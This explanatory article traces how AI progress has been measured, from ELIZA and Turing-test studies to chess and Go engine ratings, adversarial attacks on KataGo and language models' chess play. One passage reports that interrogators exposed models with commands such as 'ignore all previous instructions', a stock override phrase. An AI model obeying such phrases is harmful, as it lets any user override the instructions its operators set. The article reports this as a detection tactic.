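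The program would reply just as smoothly to "You are very octagonal". When the same pattern fit again, it used a different template so that it didn't seem to repeat itself. If a sentence contained several keywords, the program used the highest-ranked one. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because people who say that everybody laughed at them usually have someone particular in mind. His script therefore contained a few assumptions about people, but he had put them there himself, and the largest keyword list he had tried had only about 50 entries.

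When a sentence has no keyword, ELIZA either prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or reuses something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman types early on, "my boyfriend made me come here." Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had saved the earlier sentence because it contained "my" and used it because "Bullies" contained no keyword, though the question looks like the work of a perceptive therapist.

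### The ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. The tendency to credit a simple program with human qualities is now called the *ELIZA effect*.

ELIZA's role as a therapist encouraged people to credit it with understanding. Weizenbaum points out that if you tell a psychiatrist you went for a long boat ride and the reply is "Tell me about boats", you assume the psychiatrist has heard of boats and has some purpose in asking. The speaker supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks, then takes the conversation as evidence that the program has them.

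Weizenbaum thought the crucial test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it was told. He did not regard a long conversation as evidence of understanding. If a man says he isn't married and later mentions his wife, a listener who understands might infer that he is divorced or widowed, or perhaps confused. ELIZA couldn't do this because it discarded almost all of its input. Weizenbaum also saw a danger in how easily the program created an illusion of understanding, since people were starting to base important decisions on what computers printed.

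### Prizes for seeming human

Later programs also played roles that excused their mistakes. PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues described in 1972, imitated a patient with schizophrenia. A suspicious patient can change the subject or take offence without seeming less human. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), PARRY relied on pattern matching and prepared responses, as ELIZA did.

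In 1991, the businessman Hugh Loebner began sponsoring an annual contest based on Turing's game. *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016) lists the prizes as $100,000 and a gold medal for the first program that judges couldn't distinguish from a person, and a bronze medal and a smaller sum each year for the most humanlike entry. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes the contest in the late 1990s, when programs had to be ready to discuss any topic and the rules controlled typing speed so that it wouldn't reveal which contestants were machines. The 1997 winner, CONVERSE, expressed strong opinions about guests whom Bill Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before. The 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island.

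Early in the Loebner Prize's history, Shieber (1994) argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that the technology wasn't ready for it. Loebner replied that it measured the state of the art. Shieber had the better argument, at least about the annual medal. Someone won it every year, however bad the entries were, so a list of winners can't show whether programs were improving. A list of chess tournament winners has the same defect, but chess also has ratings that connect one year's players with the next. Nobody had won the Loebner gold medal when the contest ended in 2020.

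The best-known claim that a chatbot had passed the Turing test came from a different event, at the Royal Society in London in 2014. Eugene Goostman, which *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) describes as pretending to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced about a third of the judges in five-minute chats that it was human. The character excused the program's awkward English and limited knowledge. The organisers announced a pass because the share of judges convinced exceeded the 30% in Turing's prediction, but it fell well short of the standard he set for the game itself.

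### Fifty years of chess ratings

Chess programmers had a clearer task. A traditional program considers every legal move, every reply, and so on for several turns. It scores the final positions, largely by counting pieces, and then works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four turns ahead means about 1.5 million positions, and six turns means about 1.8 billion. Programs can skip many of these, but a faster computer still lets them look further ahead, so they improved with better hardware as well as better ideas.

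In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, a leading program of the time. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to a newer program, Deep Thought. Levy later led the team that built CONVERSE, which won the Loebner Prize in 1997.

Most of the ratings below come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

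| Year | Program | Rating or result |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800, a beginner's rating |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | lost to Levy, 3½–1½ |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | beat Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | just under 3500 |
| 2020 | Best program on the Swedish list | 3558 |

IBM's Deep Blue was the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament conditions. But six games are too few to show which player was stronger. Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, with a margin of error well over 100. AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when Rybka's rating passed Kasparov's 2851, then the highest human rating. Rybka's 2902 is also above Magnus Carlsen's 2014 rating of 2882.

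By this reckoning, programs took 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, gaining an average of 43 points a year. Over the next 14 years they gained another 656 points, or 47 a year. If the ratings of Rybka 1.2 and the best program of 2020 are comparable, Rybka would score only about 2 points in 100 games against the newer program. The annual figures from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another in thousands of games, also rise in a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress, and AI Impacts attributes part of it to new hardware the association introduced that year.

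The early part of this history is uncertain. AI Impacts could not find a source for the 1957 rating of 800. Another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950, before anyone had published a program that could play a full game. The later ratings come from games between programs, so the gap between the program's 3558 and Carlsen's 2882 is only a rough guide to how a match would go, though the program would undoubtedly win. Lists from the mid-2020s put the strongest engines, such as Stockfish, at around 3600. Progress at that level is hard to measure because the top engines draw most of their games against one another.

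### Go moved faster

Go was much harder for this kind of search. Players place stones on a 19-by-19 board, often with about 250 legal moves per turn, so looking four turns ahead means examining nearly 4 billion positions. Counting stones is also a poor way to judge who is winning. In early 2015, the best programs still played at the level of strong amateurs.

AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, used neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was ahead, and combined these networks with a search. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without any human games. AlphaZero then applied nearly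 the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at 3144 and AlphaGo Zero at 5185. This gain of about 2,000 points in two years is nearly as large as the best chess programs' gain over 49 years. The comparison is loose because DeepMind calculated these ratings partly from games between its own programs, which may exaggerate the improvement against other opponents. Even so, the jump shows that progress in games isn't always gradual. Go programs improved suddenly because programmers found a better method, rather than steadily refining one that already worked, as they had in chess.

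### From film subtitles to ChatGPT

Conversation programs also changed when neural networks replaced hand-written rules. In 2015 two Google researchers, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, trained a network on film subtitles and technical support chats to predict what came next. The network generated its own replies but had no stable character, so its replies could describe it as a lawyer and then, when the question was reworded, as a doctor. For Meena, a much larger Google chatbot from 2020, raters judged separately whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The percentages of replies that met each criterion averaged 79% for Meena and 86% for people.

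In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google and most researchers disagreed. Some users of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA had similarly believed in the 1960s that it understood them, although LaMDA was far more capable. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It ran on a version of GPT-3.5 trained using human preferences, and it could write essays, summarise documents and correct code as well as chat.

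GPT-3.5 was not obviously better than ELIZA at passing for a person. In a 2023 study by Jones and Bergen, people chatted online for up to five minutes with either a person or a program, then said which they thought it was. The study tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with many different instructions. Judges took GPT-3.5 for a person in 20% of games with its best instructions, and ELIZA in 22%. With 79 and 171 games respectively, this was effectively a tie. That was still a poor result for GPT-3.5, which could do so much more than a program from the 1960s. GPT-4 passed for a person in 6% to almost 50% of games, depending on its instructions, and real people did so in 66%.

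The researchers then ran a controlled version, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). GPT-4 passed for human in 54% of conversations, ELIZA again in 22%, and people in 67%. In a far larger experiment, the online game Human or Not, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes each. *Who are you?* reports that they correctly judged whether their partner was a human or a bot 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. These results are harder to interpret because the game had no weak program like ELIZA to show whether players were paying attention.

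### The three-party Turing test

All these experiments asked people to judge one partner at a time. In Turing's version, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at once and can compare them directly. Jones and Bergen (2026) tested language models this way in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released a preprint in 2025, and the paper appeared in *PNAS* in May 2026.

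The interrogator held two separate conversations on a split screen and, after at most five minutes, had to choose which partner was human. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human partner, which gave 1,023 games for analysis.

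The researchers tested some models with two sets of instructions. In the basic set, they told the model that it was in a Turing test, described the game and listed recent news. In the *persona* set, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
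|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored significantly higher in both groups, and Meta's LLaMa did so among the Prolific participants. Interrogators could usually identify ELIZA, so they weren't just guessing.

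Undergraduates were harder to fool, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life or the latest slang. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of games.

### What the persona changed

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, adding 37 points, by changing how the model presented itself. Its parameters stayed the same, and so did its ability to solve equations or answer history questions. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either group, although it could do a far wider range of tasks. A score in this test is therefore a poor guide to general competence.

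Appearing human can even require hiding competence. Interrogators' judgments were among the most accurate when they picked a partner as human for not knowing something. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as people do, not by showing what they knew. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the style of the language.

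Jones and Bergen argue that the persona doesn't invalidate the result, because every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and developers could train a model to behave the same way without a special prompt. They also argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person at least half the time. These arguments defend well the claim that the models can hold a convincing short conversation. They don't support a broader claim about intelligence, and Jones and Bergen don't make one, since they interpret the test as a measure of humanlikeness.

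GPT-4.5's 73% is odd even as a measure of humanlikeness, since a perfect imitation should score 50%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model matched people's expectations of a human better than many humans did. Some interrogators also took ELIZA for the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

### Longer tests and better judges

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that five minutes isn't long, especially when the interrogator has to split it between two conversations. It adds that Turing never specified a duration for the game; the familiar five minutes comes from his prediction. In another three-party experiment the paper cites, the interrogator correctly identified the chatbot in 9 out of 10 games.

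Jones and Bergen responded to the concern about time with a 15-minute version, which 205 Prolific participants played. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA, so both language models passed again.

Among Prolific participants, GPT-4.5 scored 76% and GPT-5 scored 59%. The extra time or the change of model could explain the difference. LLaMa gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers used it in both versions. Its score with Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. LLaMa's drop is about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it, but it is weak evidence that extra time helps interrogators a little.

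Expert judges might do better still. In the 2023 study, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate. In the three-party study, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference. But none of these studies specifically recruited experts or trained people to spot machines. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people did either, and those who did may have been better at the game in other ways.

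A Finnish experiment allowed much more time. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 judges question a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, with no time limit, in games that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They had predicted that the judges would spot the model, since it would have seen far less Finnish than English in training. They measured success as

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

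At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was 1/36, or about 0.03, where 0 means chance. With so few judges, the margin of error is about 0.3. The experiment rules out judges who are nearly always right, but not a group that is right about two-thirds of the time.

Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. When they relied on language, they were wrong more often than right, with a ratio of −0.35. Those who considered the abilities and limits of language models did better, with a ratio of 0.29. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The subject and the judges' own experience can therefore matter as much as the time they have.

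In the Finnish study, ChatGPT 5.2 also wrote its own role instructions. The researchers gave it the description of the game that participants received, asked it for a prompt that would help a language model succeed, and added only a rule about the length of its answers. Bergen had said that the earlier models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. ChatGPT 5.2 could evidently work out some of this when asked.

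### Why the two histories look different

Chess and Go have exact rules, so a computer can determine whether a move is legal and who has won. A program can therefore play millions of games against itself and learn from every result without a human judge. Ratings also have no fixed maximum, so when a new engine is stronger than the previous best, its rating will be higher.

Conversation offered none of this. Nobody could write a program that reliably decided which of two replies was better, so developers needed human judges, who were easy to impress. The goal was also unclear, because a program could win the Loebner Prize contest either by understanding questions better or by playing a character whose mistakes and evasions seemed more natural. ELIZA's successors often relied on character because adding understanding by hand was laborious. Fifty keywords might be enough for a program to play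 a therapist in a short conversation, but people can talk about anything, and each new subject needed more rules.

No common scale measured these programs between the 1960s and the 2010s, so it is hard to say exactly how little they improved. Jones and Bergen's experiments provide one reference point because they tested ELIZA alongside modern models. ELIZA scored 22%, 22% and 23% across the studies, while the best language models rose from about 50% in 2023 to 73% in 2025. These figures understate the improvement, since the 73% comes from the harder three-party test. The progress came from a new method, as it had in Go. Language models learn how to reply from huge quantities of text, so nobody has to anticipate what the user will say.

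The two kinds of program have since become more alike. Language models are now trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems and code, which can be scored automatically, much like a game. Most conversation still has no such score.

### What chess skill was good for

Many early researchers expected chess to lead to general intelligence. Claude Shannon, who wrote an influential paper on computer chess in 1949, hoped it would "act as a wedge" for more important problems (quoted by AI Impacts). After Deep Blue's victory, the press also treated chess as a sign of broader progress.

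The programs' playing strength transferred to almost no other tasks. Deep Blue couldn't play draughts, explain its moves or book a flight. AlphaZero was more general as a method, because the same learning procedure mastered three games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go. A modern language model can attempt chess, a legal question and a poem with the same parameters, although it plays chess far worse than a chess engine.

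Shannon was partly right, since methods developed for games, including search and reinforcement learning, became useful for many other problems. But people had to adapt those methods, and a program that was good at chess did not become good at anything else. A rising rating in a game is evidence of progress in that game, and any claim about other abilities needs separate tests.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

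A high rating doesn't guarantee reliable play even in the game itself. KataGo is a Go program that is stronger than any human professional when it searches far enough. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, an *adversary*, solely to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which moves led to wins.

Their first attack exploited the scoring rules. KataGo stopped playing when it was clearly winning by ordinary human standards, but the strict computer rules counted some of the adversary's hopeless stones as alive, so the adversary won. Many Go players dismissed this as a technicality. The researchers then blocked this attack and trained a new adversary, which won over 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

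The second attack wins under any normal rules. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside. A human player would notice that the ring is in danger of capture, but KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it is too late. Letting KataGo search further reduced its losses but did not eliminate them.

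Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. Ordinary amateurs could beat the adversary itself.

Elo ratings can't represent this situation. The adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points higher, and amateurs who beat the adversary should be rated higher still. But KataGo easily beats those amateurs, so no set of ratings fits all three results. A single rating works only if a player who is stronger than one opponent is also stronger than everyone that opponent can beat. This is roughly true for ordinary players, which is why ratings work so well for them, but it can fail badly against an opponent that looks for one particular weakness.

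Self-play helps explain why the weakness persisted. A program that trains against itself mostly encounters positions that strong players reach, and strong players rarely build such rings. It can play millions of games and leave an entire type of position almost unexplored. Because ordinary opponents don't reach these positions either, the weakness barely lowers the program's rating.

KataGo's developers tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the program on examples of the ring attack that had defeated it. In 2024 a group that included Pelrine, Wang and Gleave tested that version along with two other defences. One alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and the other replaced KataGo's network with a different type, a vision transformer. The defences gave some protection against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still won roughly 80% to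 90% of games against each of the three programs. Most of these adversaries used a new version of the ring attack.

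## What happens when language models play chess

When a language model recommends a chess move and explains it, a chess engine can check the move and a reader can judge the prose. Chess therefore lets researchers measure ability and fluency separately in the same answer.

### What a model has to do

A player first has to know where the pieces are. Players usually record a game as a list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", in which each side advances a pawn and brings out a knight. The list leaves out the 28 pieces that haven't moved, so a reader has to start from the opening position and apply each move in order. Another notation, FEN, describes the position itself, row by row, with letters for pieces and numbers for empty squares.

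The player then has to find the legal moves, which depend on the whole board. For example, a knight may not move if it is shielding its king from a rook. A player who misremembers the position of one piece may therefore choose an illegal move. Finally, the player has to look ahead, because a move that wins a pawn now may lose the queen two moves later.

A chess engine keeps an exact copy of the board in memory, but a language model has no such copy unless the surrounding software supplies one. Otherwise, the model has to keep track of the pieces inside the network or write out its working in intermediate tokens.

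Language models seem to play chess much worse when they have to work out the position from a list of moves. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on positions labelled with the best move according to Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Before this training, the model chose Stockfish's move about 0.6% of the time. Afterwards it did so 58% of the time, and its estimated rating was 2630. A model trained on move lists chose Stockfish's move 40% of the time, and its rating was about 500 points lower. The two models also had different training data, and each result comes from a single run, so the input format may not explain the whole gap.

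The Llama model's prompts also listed the legal moves, which removed one of the three difficulties. Still, its rating shows that a language model can play very well when trained to. The question for a general assistant is how much chess it picks up without such training.

### The odd case of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text instead of replying in a chat. Slatton (2023) reported within days that it played chess at a rating of about 1800. It beat a Stockfish setting he estimated at 1700 and lost to one he estimated at 2000. He had earlier tried GPT-4, expecting a rating of about 1000, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, even when he described the board in the prompt. Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, ran hundreds of games against engines and estimated GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating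 at about 1750.

Until then, people had mostly shared videos of ChatGPT confidently making illegal moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had argued that, with a suitable prompt, ChatGPT could play at a rating of around 1000. The new result was still surprising because the model was an older style of model than GPT-4 and generally less capable.

The prompt seems to have mattered. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the record of a game in standard notation and had it continue the game. The web contains many such records, and in a game between strong players the most probable next move is usually a good one, so predicting the text is nearly the same task as playing well. In a chat, the game record is part of a conversation, and game records seldom continue as conversations.

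A year later, newer chat models had not caught up. The blogger Dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish on its lowest setting, and all of them did badly except GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes it as giving Stockfish a run for its money. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* lists the four explanations Dynomight proposed:

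- Large models learn chess in pretraining, but instruction tuning destroys the skill.
- OpenAI trained GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some versions of the transformer, the type of network behind these models, suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model needs enough chess among the rest.

The first explanation can't be complete, because GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had also been instruction-tuned. Dynomight soon emphasized the chat format more. Willison (2024) reports that, after extensive work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play much better, close to the level of the older model. GPT-4o must therefore have had more chess ability than its ordinary chat answers showed.

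Training data probably mattered too. OpenAI has said that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated above 1800. If GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had similar data, a rating of 1750 to 1800 is about what good imitation would produce. Its play may also have been less dependable than you would expect from its rating. One player, commenting in *Could illegal moves be explicitly prohibited in the prompt*, estimated its strength at around 2000 in ordinary play but called it "very uneven".

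### Games against a random mover

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models against a very weak opponent, a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black. On its turn it could request the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it gave three invalid replies in a row or used ten exchanges without moving. The table gives the average results for the 44 models that scored above zero.

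| | Won | Drew | Lost by checkmate | Lost by failing to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 reasoning models | 45.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| 29 other models | 0.7% | 24.6% | 2.8% | 71.9% |

The random mover hardly ever checkmated an opponent. Most of the other models' games ended because the model didn't produce a valid reply, although it could have asked for a list of legal moves and copied one. GPT-4o followed the procedure better but drew 90% of its games and won one. Its games lasted 195 half-moves on average, close to the limit of 200, so it usually kept making legal moves without delivering checkmate. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at medium effort, won all 30 of its games in an average of 40 half-moves.

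All these models could have held a fluent conversation about chess strategy. But their scores depended on choosing actions in the right format as well as on playing chess. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, the score of o4-mini at low effort rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, and Grok 3 Mini's rose from 61.7% to 71.7%. (A draw counts as half a win in these scores.) Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score by 27 points and o4-mini's by 8, compared with runs that used the same board notation.

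Kolasani and colleagues then played the best models against Dragon, an engine whose levels correspond to ratings on the website Chess.com. They estimated that o3 at low effort had a rating of 758, compared with an average of 611 for the site's users.

o3's results were uneven across levels. It scored 71.9% against a level rated 750, which on its own suggests a rating of about 910, and 3.0% against a level rated 1375, which suggests about 770. Since the overall estimate is lower than both, o3 must have done worse than expected against the weaker levels, perhaps partly because timeouts counted as losses. Although o3 beat nearly every opponent that moved at random, it played only slightly better than an average amateur.

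### Knowing the rules and judging a position

Games show that a model is weak at chess but not where it goes wrong. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tests models without tools on 3,500 questions in five categories, ordered as people learn chess, from the rules to explaining ideas. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 97% on questions about the rules, such as listing the legal moves or working out the position after several moves.

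Its score fell to 40% on five-option questions about who was winning and by how much, where guessing would score 20%. People might not do much better, since the right answer is an engine's numerical evaluation, which players rarely have to estimate. The models' average of only 17.4% on short tactical puzzles is more telling.

Reasoning raised GPT-5's overall score from 44.0% to 79.3%, and models tested with and without it gained an average of 14.7 points. But GPT-5 still made some basic errors. It sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece, then recommended a move that was illegal on the real board. Adding a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt improved results significantly, so some errors that looked like poor planning came from misreading the position.

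In other cases, GPT-5 analysed the position correctly and then chose the wrong move. Similarly, GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme and then failed to follow it.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) ran over 800 games with 13 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all the models played poorly when the instructions forbade written reasoning. Some, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still played competently when given only the history of moves, so they could keep track of a game from its moves. However, no model beat Maia-1100, a program built to play like a human amateur, and some lost to a program that moved at random.

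### A tiny model that solves puzzles

Several groups have trained language models on chess and taken high puzzle scores as evidence that the models understand the game. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested this inference by training KinGPT, a model with only 25 million parameters, on about 13 million positions paired with their best moves. The training data contained no sentences about chess, and KinGPT can't write any.

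KinGPT solved 74.5% of 300 puzzles that required forcing checkmate in one to three moves. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on chess books, websites and games, solved 16.1%. Tang also compared KinGPT with C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that explains its moves. Across 20 puzzle themes, KinGPT found the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles and C1-4B in 53.6%, though the two answered different samples.

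Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the scores of chess-trained models. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because a small model's success doesn't show how a larger one reached its answers. It does show that a model can achieve such a puzzle score without any understanding it could put into words. It also fits C1-4B's loss of all 32 full games that researchers at Princeton University had it play. A puzzle always contains a winning move, but most positions in a game don't, and a player has to handle dozens of them in a row.

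The chess-trained models were also sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. The ChessGPT paper had reported that telling the model a checkmate was available raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%. On Tang's puzzles, the same kind of hint raised accuracy only from 27.9% to 30.5%. In the general model that ChessGPT was built on, the hint lowered the share of legal moves from 19.3% to 3.1%. In another general model of the same size, it raised that share from 5.5% to 20.0%.

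### Joining a chess network to a language model

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) describes QUEEN, which combines a chess network with a fluent language model. The chess network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned largely through self-play. It has 240 million parameters and plays at a nearly superhuman level without search, but it outputs only moves and evaluations. The language model, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and almost no training in chess.

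The Princeton team built QUEEN in four steps:

1. They added new layers between the layers of the language model. While the language model writes, these layers pass it the chess network's internal activity for the current position.
2. They trained only the new layers, along with new tokens for the squares and pieces. The training used questions that a program could mark, such as which pieces stand on a certain row, which moves are legal, and what the board will look like after up to eight moves.
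3. They fine-tuned the model on about 8,400 explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol had written, after removing any that recommended an illegal move or a serious mistake.
4. They had the model improve its own explanations over seven rounds.

After the second step, the model answered new questions about the rules and current position with about 99% accuracy. After the third, it wrote fluent explanations but recommended weak and even illegal moves, even though its training examples contained no illegal recommendations and it had just learned to list legal moves. As with the models that copied ChatGPT, a few thousand good answers were enough to teach the form of an explanation but not the judgement behind it. The model's rating at this stage was 1782.

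The fourth step uses an idea from AlphaZero, which used search to find better moves and then trained its network to produce them without searching. QUEEN does this in words, by proposing three moves and explaining the position that would result from each. A second language model combines those explanations into a new one for the original position. If Stockfish rates the new line of play above the old one, the new explanation becomes training data. After seven rounds, QUEEN's rating had risen to 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster on the website Lichess.

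Most of this ability depends on the chess network. When the team removed it and gave the language model the same position as text, the model lost every game. It avoided a mistake on its first move in 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the complete version at the same stage. Mahowald and colleagues had expected separate modules to supply some of the functional competence that language models lacked, and QUEEN is a clear example of this.

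### Rating against fluency

The Princeton team compared QUEEN with C1-4B and three commercial models. Each played 32 games against engines of different strengths. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored their written explanations from 1 to 5, using Stockfish's analysis. Fluency covers grammar, clarity and readability. The last column shows conceptual coherence, the team's term for whether an explanation uses ideas such as forks and pins correctly and describes what the moves actually do.

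| Model | Rating | First move not a mistake, ordinary positions | Fluency | Use of chess ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1-4B | lost all 32 games | 38.8% | 4.94 | 2.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 4.96 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 4.99 | 3.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 4.98 | 3.30 |
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 4.45 | 2.76 |

C1-4B lost every game, yet its fluency score is within 0.05 of the best. QUEEN is by far the strongest player and the least fluent writer. Fluency scores have saturated on this scale, so they no longer distinguish a model that plays a sound move 39% of the time from one that does so 89% of the time. Someone learning chess from these explanations couldn't use the quality of the English to tell which models to trust.

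The last column shows that among the four models other than QUEEN, better players generally used chess ideas more accurately. But QUEEN scored below GPT-5.6 Luna despite having a rating 875 points higher. Its training selected for better lines of play but didn't check whether a move described as a fork was actually a fork. Bhaskar and colleagues think such errors can pass from one round of explanations to the next.

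Small differences in reliability add up over a game. If mistakes were independent, QUEEN would get through 40 moves without one about 31% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 1% of the time. (A mistake here is a move that lowers the expected score by at least 10 points out of 100.)

The comparison's main weakness is its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also a contestant and had written QUEEN's first training explanations. Sol gave itself the highest score in each of the last two columns. Human judges might rank Sol and Gemini differently, but they would be less likely to overturn the main finding, because Sol would have to be very wrong about C1-4B's English for that model's fluency to match its chess.

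The ratings are also imprecise. By the usual formula, 32 games against these opponents leave a margin of error of about 160 to 220 points. QUEEN's 496-point lead over Gemini is too large to be luck, but Gemini's 130-point lead over Sol could easily be. The team would have liked more games, but a single one with Sol often cost more than $15. C1-4B lost all 32 games, which doesn't give it a meaningful rating because the weakest opponent was rated 1978. A player rated 1400 would also have had about a 70% chance of losing them all.

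### How much have general models improved?

o3's rating of 758 and Sol's 2071 are not directly comparable, because the first is on the Chess.com scale and the second is on the Lichess scale, where ratings are much higher. The 1,300-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much general models improved in a year or so. An average Chess.com user is rated 611, while Liu and colleagues put Maia-1100 at about 1600 on Lichess and describe this as roughly average for a human player.

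Relative to those averages, o3 was about 150 points above an ordinary player and Sol is about 470 above. This correction is rough because the two sites have different users and the two studies used different prompts and levels of effort. It suggests a real improvement of a few hundred points, enough to turn a slightly above-average amateur into a strong one. No general model in the 2025 tests could beat Maia-1100, but Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro now have ratings well above it.

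The Princeton team did not test GPT-6 Astra. Astra did far better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, so it may play chess better too, but skill at one kind of game may not predict skill at the other. The ratings in the table are best read as a minimum for what general models could do by October 2026.

### Poker and Werewolf

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, run Game Arena, a platform where language models play games against one another. It began with chess, in which both players can see the whole position and talking doesn't help. It has since added poker, in which players must weigh risks without seeing their opponents' cards, and Werewolf, in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion.

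According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in chess, poker and Werewolf when the last two games were added. This is some evidence for a shared ability, since the three games have little in common on the surface. But Google made the winning models and ran the platform, and newer models have since appeared. Ranking language models against one another also can't show whether the best of them plays poker well by human standards.

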